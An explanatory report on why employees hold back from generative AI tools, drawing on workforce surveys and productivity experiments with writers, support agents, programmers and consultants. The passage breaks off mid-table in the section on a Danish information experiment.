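# Why employees hold back from AI tools that raise measured productivity

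## What adoption means and how much workers use AI

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, that produces text, images or computer code when a person types a request. In controlled experiments, people with such a tool have finished writing, programming and customer-support tasks faster or better than people without one. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, cited some of these experiments as signs of higher productivity to come, but added that nobody knew how far AI had become part of ordinary production. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported tracker figures showing that by May 2026 about 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours. Many employees who have a tool never open it, while others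 override its output or use it without telling anyone.

### Access, adoption, reliance and disclosure

People often say "AI use" when they mean one of four things. *Access* means an employee has a tool available for work. *Adoption* means starting to use a tool for work and continuing to use it. The share of people offered a tool who use it is the *take-up*. *Reliance* is how often a person follows an AI's output when they have it. *Disclosure* is telling others that one used AI.

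A worker can have access to an AI tool and use it often without relying on its output or telling a manager about it. An insurance clerk, for example, may have a company licence and open the tool every week, but throw away most of its drafts and never mention it to a manager. More licences would change nothing for this clerk, who already has one. Reliance can also vary by task. Elizabeth Bloch, a Louisiana employment lawyer interviewed for the Associated Press (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *‘I don’t need help’*), uses ChatGPT to make letters more diplomatic. She has also tried AI for legal research and found it prone to making things up. A survey would count her as an adopter whether or not she relied on AI for research.

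Reliance also differs from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the research, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. An employee may distrust a system and still have to follow it.

### Why more reliance is not always better

Suppose an employee approves or rejects 100 insurance claims, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. Alone, the employee gets 70 right. The AI gets 80 right, but not the same ones:

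| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employee right at first | 60 | 10 |
| Employee wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

Suppose an employee judges 100 claims, then sees an AI's answers and disagrees with 30 of them. On 20 of those the AI is right, and an employee who keeps the first answer *under-relies* on the AI, which means rejecting its output when following it would have given a better result. On the other 10 the employee is right, and switching is *over-reliance*, which means following the AI when one's own judgement would have done better. The remaining 70 claims can't be used to assess reliance, because the employee and the AI gave the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the same four cases, in which a person keeps or changes a first answer that is right or wrong, and the same limit on what agreement can show.

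An employee who ignores the AI scores 70, and one who always copies it scores 80. A third employee also scores 80 (60 + 12 + 8) by switching to the AI's answer on 12 of the 20 claims where the AI is right and 2 of the 10 where it is wrong. This employee follows the AI in 14 of the 30 disagreements. The best possible score is 90. Pressing the third employee to follow the AI more often would raise the score only if the extra switches fell mainly on the 8 claims where the employee wrongly rejected the AI's answer, rather than on the 8 where the employee was right to reject it.

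In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help both under-relied and over-relied on it. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be used to work out which error lost more answers. Skill at the task did not make a team good at using AI, as one strong team under-relied and a weak one over-relied. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. It is uncertain how much of this applies to experienced staff, since 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

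### How many workers use AI

The latest American figures come from *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's page tracking its workforce surveys. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Gallup counts the whole 53% as AI users, which includes both a person who asked a chatbot for help with three emails since January and a programmer who works with one all day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), released by Gallup in November, adds that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

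A second series comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, in which the academic economists Bick, Blandin and Deming asked employed Americans aged 18 to 64 one yes-or-no question: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The table shows their answers beside Gallup's, which Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

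| Quarter | Gallup: a few times a year or more | Gallup: a few times a week or more | Gallup: daily | Bick and colleagues: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 35% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | – | – | 41% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 43% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | – |

Both series rise, but Gallup's is higher throughout, probably partly because of how the questions are worded. Gallup offers a scale of frequencies and counts even a few times a year as use, whereas a person who has tried ChatGPT twice may well answer "no" when simply asked whether they use AI. Pew Research Center asked about chatbots in particular, and its figure is lower still. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 38% of employed adults in February 2026 ever used them for tasks at work.

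The gap widens when pollsters ask how much work people do with AI instead of how often they use it. In Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*, 21% of workers surveyed in September 2025 said they did at least some of their work with AI, and 65% said they used it not much or not at all. A month earlier, Gallup had counted 45% of workers as users. The surveys also draw on different panels and age groups, so the wording of the questions may not explain all of the difference.

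The Census Bureau provides a clearer example because it changed the question within a single survey. Until late 2025, it asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; then it began to ask about use in any business function. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) calculates that the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, between the old series and the new one, an increase far too large to be a few weeks of real growth.

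Allen also explains how three different figures for late 2025 can all be right. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. The figures differ partly because most firms are tiny, while most employees work for large firms, which are more likely to adopt AI. The 78% also covers robots, autonomous vehicles and older kinds of machine learning. For large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the share was 54%. Allen regards the survey behind the last two figures as a good upper bound on access to AI at work. For large language models, the gap between access and adoption was therefore about 13 percentage points, but it can't be measured exactly because some workers use AI without their employer's knowledge or approval.

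Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes test interviews with 48 people in four countries, who mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out AI inside search tools or business systems. The answer category "daily" was also too broad, because it combined people who used AI once a day with people who used it many times a day.

Averages for the whole workforce hide differences between jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. Across four survey rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, 81% of computer programmers used it at work, compared with 15% of stockers and order fillers and 8% of receptionists. Nobody in the sample used it for driving trucks or collecting specimens from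 patients.

Job type does not fully explain adoption, however, because people with the same job often differ. In two out of five occupations, between 20% and 50% of workers used the technology. No task had an adoption rate above 70%. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They also found that published scores of how strongly AI should affect each occupation predicted between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption, depending on the score. Clerical work in particular had lower adoption than its scores suggested. The economists suspect that modest technical skills and rules on compliance or data privacy are the reasons.

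### Why people with access do not use it

Gallup put the question to employees directly in February 2026, as part of a survey of 23,717 people. The answers below come only from those whose organisation makes AI available, which is a smaller group. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, compares people who do not use AI with those who use it less often than a few times a week:

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
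|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

The percentages add up to far more than 100, which means many people gave more than one reason. Privacy worries are nearly as common among infrequent users as among non-users, so they do little to explain why some people never start using AI. The two groups differ much more on ethical opposition (18 points) and doubts about usefulness (17 points). Less often, non-users said they had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful (about a quarter) or did not feel ready to use it well (about two in ten), as O'Brien and Sanders report.

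Gallup's figures do not separate the different things workers may mean by "ethically opposed," but studies of particular occupations give some idea. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write code and invited those who did not regularly use AI for coding to explain why. Their ethical reasons included environmental harm and AI companies' practices. Most of the artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly disliked the technology and chose not to use it. Some had tried it in the early 2020s and stopped, either because the results were not good enough or because they had learned more about the ethical concerns.

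Some people refuse to use AI because of ethical concerns, but others use it despite them. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), 30% of product managers had ethical concerns, including bias, the environment and the loss of their own skills, while 72% of the same group believed that AI improved the quality of their work. Gallup's figure of 25% among infrequent users is consistent with this.

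The reasons workers give also depend on which answers a survey offers. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, an earlier survey, found that the most common major reason for never having used a chatbot at work was having no use for one in the job (36%). Other major reasons were lack of interest (22%), not knowing how to use one (10%) and an employer who did not allow it (9%). Pew did not report ethics as a reason. Its non-users also included people without access, so the differences between the two surveys' percentages do not show that workers changed their minds over time.

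Some of this non-use is perfectly sensible. A nurse who spends the day taking blood samples has little to gain from a chatbot, and a lawyer who must check every citation may lose more time than the tool saves. Bick and colleagues put the decision into a small model. Worker *i* adopts AI for task *t* when the productivity gain, gₜ, is at least as large as that worker's cost of adopting it, χᵢₜ. The cost has three parts:

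χᵢₜ = μₜ + ξᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here μₜ is a barrier that everyone faces on the task, such as confidential data that managers do not want on an outside platform. The term ξᵢ covers the person's skills, beliefs, preferences and past experience, while εᵢₜ is whatever remains for that person on that task. A worker whose cost exceeds the gain does not adopt. The model usefully separates the job from the person, but it counts a mistaken belief about AI as a cost just like a real one, so we cannot use it to determine which non-users are right to stay away.

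Survey answers can't establish why employees hold back from AI, because a stated reason need not be the cause. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, told O'Brien and Sanders that she uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own presentation slides, since "it took me time to hone up my skill". On a questionnaire she might tick "prefer my present way of working", which would not record her pride in that skill. People may also keep quiet about a reason that embarrasses them, or not know it themselves. Comparing non-users with infrequent users doesn't settle the cause either, because doubts about usefulness may keep people from starting, but a few months of use may also remove the doubts. An experiment can separate these two explanations, because researchers change one condition for randomly chosen people and then observe what they do.

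## The experiments that measured productivity gains

### Writing

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in January and February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals (marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers) through the survey platform Prolific. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes that resembled work in their own occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and were told they could use it on the second task if they found it useful. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to register for something. Experienced professionals from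 the same occupation graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them, and participants earned a bonus for good grades.

The half of participants without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes to complete the second task. The half with it took 11 minutes (40%) less, and their texts scored 18% higher. MIT News reported the same figures when the journal *Science* published the study in July 2023. The study tested an early chatbot, so these figures are not an estimate of how much time a current one saves.

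Four in five people who could use ChatGPT did, and they relied on it almost completely. A third of the group handed in its first answer unedited. Just over half said they had edited the text, but most of these were active for no more than two minutes after pasting it in. Longer editing did not lead to better grades, and the finished texts scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers had mixed in with them. People added very little because the tasks required clear, generic prose and did not depend on exact facts or knowledge of a particular company.

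Noy and Zhang then asked the participants whether they used ChatGPT in their real jobs. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it for work in the past week, compared with 18% of the others. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. Because participants had been randomly assigned to the groups, the gap of about 15 points shows that trying ChatGPT led some people to keep using it. Lack of experience was therefore one cause of non-use in early 2023, but there were others, since more than half of the people who had tried ChatGPT in the experiment, and had mostly liked it, were not using it at work in a given week.

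The non-users fell into three groups of about equal size. One group did not know about ChatGPT or had no account. Another had employers who did not allow it or usually could not access it during the workday. The rest said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. A short trial can help people in the first group, but it cannot lift a ban or supply that information. Even the users rated ChatGPT lower at work (3.7 out of 5) than they had in the experiment (4.4).

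### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents at a large business-software company who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Most of them worked in the Philippines. Mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the company gave many of the agents an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models and trained further on past support chats. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and the agent could send, change or ignore them.

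Agents received the assistant in different months because the firm that supplied it had only two people to run the training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which sets the change in agents' work after they got access against the change over the same months among agents without it. Before access, agents solved about two customer problems an hour. Access raised that by 0.3, or 15%, with no clear change in customer satisfaction.

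This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because managers chose who went first. Agents who got the assistant were already more productive than the others, and ignoring such differences between individuals raises the estimated gain from 15% to 24%. The company also ran a small randomised pilot, in which the 22 agents who got the assistant made similar gains. But the records of the pilot's control group are missing, so the researchers had to compare those 22 with other colleagues.

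The agents had good reason to work faster, since managers estimated that bonuses for speed and solved problems made up 20% to 40% of the agents' pay. Yet they followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions on average. A suggestion counted as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. The middle half of agents followed between 23% and 50%. Agents on the same team also differed by this much, so differences in how strongly offices encouraged the tool can't fully explain the variation.

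Agents ignored 62% of the assistant's suggestions, but they may not have been relying on it too little, because nobody knows how many of those suggestions were better than what the agents wrote instead. Output rose by about 25% among the fifth of agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month, and by 10% among the fifth who followed the fewest. But agents chose how much to follow, so those who followed a lot may have had customers whose problems the assistant handled well.

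Agents also followed more suggestions over time. The third who were most sceptical at the start followed fewer than 20% of suggestions in the first month, and raised that rate by more than half within five months. Agents with over a year in the job began at 30%, compared with 37% among those with less than three months, and the two groups then converged. Individual agents also increased their rates, so the rise did not come only from sceptics leaving the company. An employer who judged the rollout after four weeks would have underestimated how often agents would later follow the suggestions.

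The most skilled agents came to follow the assistant's suggestions as readily as everyone else, but they solved no more problems per hour with it, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that these agents were accepting adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves, which would be over-reliance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used occasional software failures to see what agents had learned. When the assistant went down, agents who had followed it closely from the start still handled chats faster than they had before they ever used it, while agents who had mostly ignored it did not. Failures were rare and not random, so the estimates are rough, but they fit a simple explanation. Agents who never send a suggested reply never see how a customer reacts to it, so those who reject the tool early can keep rejecting it because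 they miss the experience that might change their minds. The final version of the study was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a more recent field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. In its survey of agents, 77% agreed that the assistant's suggestions made them faster, while 64% agreed that the suggestions were good. Some agents evidently found the tool useful without thinking highly of its output, perhaps because a mediocre draft can still save typing. However, the survey recorded agents' opinions about their speed, and programmers have turned out to be poor judges of how fast they work.

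### Programming

The best-known early result for programmers comes from a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot took 56% less time than those without it, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The paper also points out that this task was unusually well suited to AI. A basic web server is a standard exercise, so the model had probably seen many like it in training, and most programming work is very different.

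Harder tasks gave smaller gains. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a company trial in which all the developers first learned to use the firm's AI coding features. They then did the same task, designed to resemble the company's real work, with the features switched on for some and off for others. Becker and colleagues cite the speed-up as 21%.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs rather than set tasks. They analysed three experiments that companies had run in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to buy Copilot. Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture each gave a random group of developers access and made the rest wait. The third company, an unnamed large electronics manufacturer, invited everyone within weeks but in random order. The main measure was the number of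 *pull requests*, finished pieces of code that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 46%, because developers' output varies a lot from week to week. The estimates for the three companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%. Effects on quality also differed between companies. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, while at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile code succeeded.

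Around 30% to 40% of the developers never tried Copilot, although it worked inside the software they already used and required no other investment. Cui and colleagues counted anyone who used it once as an adopter, even those who soon gave up, so the share who kept using it was smaller than the share counted as adopters.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. The company sent two reminders in February 2023, and within two weeks take-up had reached 42.5%. Some of the early non-users had probably just overlooked an email. The reminders may not explain the whole increase, because ChatGPT had also appeared by then and made people curious about such tools. Accenture added training and asked managers to encourage their teams. Take-up rose faster there, then levelled off at a little over 60%.

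Developers who used Copilot accepted about 25% of its suggestions. At Microsoft, newer employees were more likely than longer-serving ones to try it (82% against 72%) and to still be using it months later. Cui and colleagues had only anecdotes about why people did or didn't use it. Their experiments show that having access to Copilot and finding it easy to try were not enough to get every developer to use it, but they don't show what else was needed.

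### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

When so many people decline a tool, "the effect of AI" can mean two different things. The *offer effect* is the difference in average output between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not, including the people who never opened the tool. Economists call it the *intention-to-treat effect*. The *use effect* is the gain for those who used the tool because of the offer. The second can be worked out from the first:

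use effect = offer effect ÷ (share using the tool with the offer − share using it without)

Suppose 100 workers each produce 10 reports a month. Their company offers them an AI tool and 60 use it, while nobody in a similar group without the offer uses one. The first group's output rises 12%, from 1,000 reports to 1,120. If the 40 who declined still produce 10 reports each, the 60 users produced the extra 120, or two more each. Their output therefore rose 20%, which is 12% ÷ 0.6.

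The calculation assumes that the offer changes nothing for people who do not use the tool, which can easily be false. If the offer came with a training day that made all 100 workers 3% more productive, only 9 of the 12 points would be due to the tool, and the gain per user would be 15%. Accenture's training session could have had such an effect, although it dealt mainly with Copilot.

Cui and colleagues calculated both effects for the months before the control groups got access:

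| Change in pull requests | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +3.9% | +22.2% |
| Accenture | +9.4% | +18.7% |
| Both combined | +4.7% | +20.2% |

None of these six figures is statistically significant, but they show how much the two effects can differ. Dividing the first Microsoft figure by the second gives about 0.18, which means that the offer raised the share of developers using Copilot by an average of only 18 percentage points over the period, because most of those who signed up did so near the end. The same calculation for Accenture gives about 50 points. A manager at Microsoft who compared the two groups might have concluded that Copilot did almost nothing, when the main problem was that few people were using it.

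Noy and Zhang's result needs the opposite correction, because 10% to 20% of their control group also used ChatGPT. The offer therefore raised use by 60 to 70 percentage points rather than 80. By the same formula, a saving of 11 minutes per person offered ChatGPT comes to roughly 16 to 18 minutes per person who used it because of the offer.

The use effect applies to the people who chose to use the tool and may not hold for those who declined. In the example, forcing the remaining 40 workers to use the tool would raise their output by 20% only if they stood to gain as much as the 60 who volunteered. If they declined because the tool was no help with their work, making them use it would add nothing and could do harm, but if they just missed an email, they might gain the full 20%. The experiment gives the same 12% in either case, so its result can't be used to tell which reason applies.

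Cui and colleagues have some evidence that the users were not typical. They also estimated the effect without relying on random assignment, by comparing developers who had adopted Copilot with those who had not yet adopted it, and found a combined gain of only 6%. This estimate was well below the experimental one at Microsoft and well above it at Accenture, so no single correction would turn a figure for some users into a figure for everybody. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, as published in *Management Science*, notes in its abstract that the results vary across experiments.

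### Consulting

All of these figures average over tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and released the results as a working paper in September 2023. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the study and marks its publication in the journal *Organization Science*. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it.

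Some consultants worked on developing and launching a new product, which involved analysis, persuasive writing and coming up with ideas. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

The researchers designed another assignment so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend a brand strategy using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong answer, but the notes contained a clue to the right one. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the clue. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction.

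Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and cannot do a *jagged frontier*, because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. When consultants worked on a task beyond that frontier, GPT-4 gave them a fluent, plausible analysis with no sign that it was mistaken, and many followed it. They were skilled people doing work much like their own, and the introduction to GPT-4 did not prevent them from relying on it too much.

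The experiment shows that AI can help an employee with one task and hurt their work on the next without the employee noticing the difference. A consultant who never used GPT-4 would have done much worse on the product assignment but better on the brand strategy. The fall from 84.5% to 60% does not measure how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers picked a case on which they knew it would fail. Later models may well find the clue.

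### Developers who were slower but felt faster

The gap between perceived and measured productivity is clearest in an experiment by Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years. They listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. For nearly every job, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI.

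The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

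The 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing developers to use AI, since on the AI-allowed jobs they could use any tool or none. They could have avoided the slowdown by ignoring the AI whenever it hindered them, but they did not, presumably because they did not notice that it did. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* attributes the lost time to finding and correcting errors, directing the AI and waiting for it to finish. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, where the projects were large and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew the code extremely well.

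With 16 developers, the estimate is imprecise, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that the result does not show that AI is useless for other kinds of work, or for the same developers using later models. It does, however, show that experienced professionals can be badly wrong about whether a tool saves them time, even after weeks of using it.

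The same error could affect any survey that asks workers how much AI helps them, including the one at Alibaba. The developers overestimated how much AI helped them, so their error cannot explain why other workers avoid AI. But the error does make an enthusiastic colleague's estimate poor evidence, and a sceptic can reasonably discount it.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, when many programmers had moved on to *agents* such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent carries out a whole job by itself, editing files and running programs, instead of only suggesting the next lines of code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 jobs.

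| | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The ten returning developers went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year, but both intervals in the second experiment include zero. METR also considers the figures unreliable because the experiment required people to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused.

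Some developers would not join METR's experiment, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

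Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. Using AI throughout would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. But if the developer keeps the four jobs that AI speeds up out of the experiment, only the other six are measured, and the measured saving is zero. Losing the most enthusiastic developers has the same effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

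The size of the bias is hard to estimate because developers withheld the jobs on which they *expected* AI to save time, and the first experiment had shown how wrong such expectations could be. METR still believes, partly from conversations with the participants, that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year before. Working time was also hard to measure, since a developer may start an agent on one job and work on something else until it finishes, leaving it unclear how many minutes to count towards each job.

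In 2022, Microsoft could hardly get one developer in ten to sign up for Copilot within two weeks. In 2025, when METR tried to repeat its study, it struggled to find developers who would do without AI for half their work. The Next Web overstated the problem when it reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part, since 57 did. The two groups of developers differ in many ways, and a strong preference for a tool does not prove that it saves time, but programmers' reluctance to use AI was clearly not permanent.

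### When an average gain is a reason to adopt

An average gain is a good reason for a particular worker to adopt a tool if that worker resembles the people who produced the gain. Skill and experience make the most difference here. The table gives the estimated gains from three of the studies:

| Study | Less skilled or newer workers | More skilled or longer-serving workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: problems solved per hour | +36% (lowest fifth by skill) | no gain (highest fifth) |
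| Cui and colleagues: three measures of coding output at Microsoft | +27% to +39% | +8% to +13% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues: score on the consulting task | +31% (lower half) | +11% (upper half) |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant, and some of the longer-serving developers had stopped using Copilot, which lowers their figure. But the difference is in the same direction in every row. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, finds the same pattern in many other controlled studies, and adds that real workplaces often lack the conditions under which those gains appeared.

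A little arithmetic shows why experts may gain less from the same tool. Let *T* be the time a job takes by hand, *c* the time needed to instruct the AI and check its answer, and *p* the chance that the answer is good enough to use. If it is not, the worker throws it away and does the job by hand after all. The expected time with AI is then

c + (1 − p)T

which is less than *T* only when *p* is greater than *c/T*. Suppose that instructing and checking take 10 minutes and half of the answers are usable. A novice who needs 40 minutes by hand will take 30 on average with AI, a saving of 10. An expert who needs 15 minutes by hand will take 17.5, and loses time. Across the two of them the tool saves 14%, and a company that published this average would be telling the truth. The expert would still be right to do such jobs by hand, and might sensibly use AI for longer ones.

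Real experts often check answers faster than novices, which gives them more reason to adopt the tool. The formula also assumes that the worker notices every bad answer. The consultants with the brand strategy case did not, and the result was a wrong recommendation to a client rather than a few wasted minutes. Saving 25% of the time on other tasks is a weak reason to adopt the tool where mistakes are serious and hard to see.

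Workers also care about what happens to the time they save. Noy and Zhang paid participants for good texts, and the support agents earned bonuses for solving more problems. Most office workers depend instead on being promoted and keeping their jobs, and Noy and Zhang suggest that these incentives may reward visible effort or a recognisable personal style. An employee with these incentives can accept the studies' results and still see little to gain from handing in text written by ChatGPT.

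The evidence for adopting AI is about as good as workplace evidence gets for a new support agent who handles common technical questions and earns a bonus for speed. It is much weaker for a senior specialist whose work depends on knowledge the tool lacks. The specialist cannot settle the question by trying AI for a week and judging by feel, because METR's developers used it for longer and still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The specialist would learn more by listing twenty ordinary jobs, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI on each, and recording how many minutes each takes, provided the list includes jobs where one result of the toss would be unwelcome.

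## Danish workers who were told how much time AI would save

The simplest explanation for why employees hold back from AI is that they do not know how much time it would save them. If so, telling them should get many started. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard tested this on about 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024, a year after ChatGPT came out.

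Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which can reach every Dane through a digital mailbox. They invited about 100,000 people in 11 occupations that ChatGPT seemed likely to affect: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisors, human resources staff, IT support workers, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Only about 18% completed the survey, but the office could match their answers to official registers of jobs, earnings and wealth. The registers showed that respondents were slightly older and more experienced than the people invited, but otherwise similar. The economists also randomly varied the prize for taking part. Bigger prizes brought in more people, who gave much the same answers, so reluctance to fill in surveys probably did not distort the results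 much.

### Expecting large savings without planning to use ChatGPT

Workers said whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague needed to do each of six typical tasks in their occupation equally well, meaning that a reviewer could not tell whether the colleague had used ChatGPT. Halving the time is a demanding standard, since a tool that saved 40% would count as "small or no time savings". Workers later answered the same question about themselves.

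Workers thought ChatGPT could halve an average colleague's time on about 37% of tasks, and their own on about 32%. People who had never used it were nearly as optimistic about their own tasks as people who had (30.6% against 32.6%). Almost everyone had heard of ChatGPT, and 41% had used it for work, from 65% of marketing professionals to 12% of financial advisors.

Yet workers planned to use ChatGPT within two weeks for only about 23% of the tasks on which they thought it could halve their time. The table splits their plans by experience:

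| Share of tasks for which workers planned to use ChatGPT | It could halve their time | It could not |
|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT before | 36.3% | 8.3% |
| Had never used ChatGPT | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Both groups were several times more likely to plan on using ChatGPT for tasks where they expected it to save a lot of time, but past use was just as strongly related to their plans. A worker who had never tried ChatGPT and expected it to halve the time a task took was less likely to plan on using it than an earlier user who expected little from it. This does not prove that trying ChatGPT would have changed the non-users' minds, because people who like new tools are more likely to have tried one already. Trying it did persuade some people in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but not most.

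### What happened when workers learned the experts' view

To find out whether beliefs affect use, Humlum and Vestergaard tried to change the beliefs of a random group of workers.

One of OpenAI's GPT models first rated each task, using the same "halve the time" test. The researchers then rated all 66 tasks themselves, agreed with the model on every one, and checked the ratings with industry specialists and technology experts. About 6,000 workers saw these expert ratings beside their own answers, with a sentence or two of explanation for each task. Another 6,000 or so saw only a summary of their own answers. Both groups then reported how much time they thought ChatGPT would save them and whether they planned to use it. Two weeks later, about 4,000 of them reported what they had done.

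Some workers had rated ChatGPT lower than the experts and others had rated it higher, so the information should have pushed their beliefs in opposite directions. To allow for this, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁D + β₂T + β₃(T × D)

*Y* is an outcome, such as the share of the six tasks for which a worker planned to use ChatGPT. *T* is 1 for workers who saw the expert ratings and 0 for the rest. *D* is the average difference between a worker's initial estimates and the experts' ratings, and is negative if the worker underestimated ChatGPT. The effect of seeing the ratings on a worker's outcome is β₂ + β₃D.

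Take a worker who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for none of the six tasks when the experts thought it could for three. For this worker, *D* is −0.5, and the estimates give these effects:

| Outcome | β₂ | β₃ | Effect on this worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about own time savings, straight afterwards | −0.021 | −0.149 | +5 percentage points |
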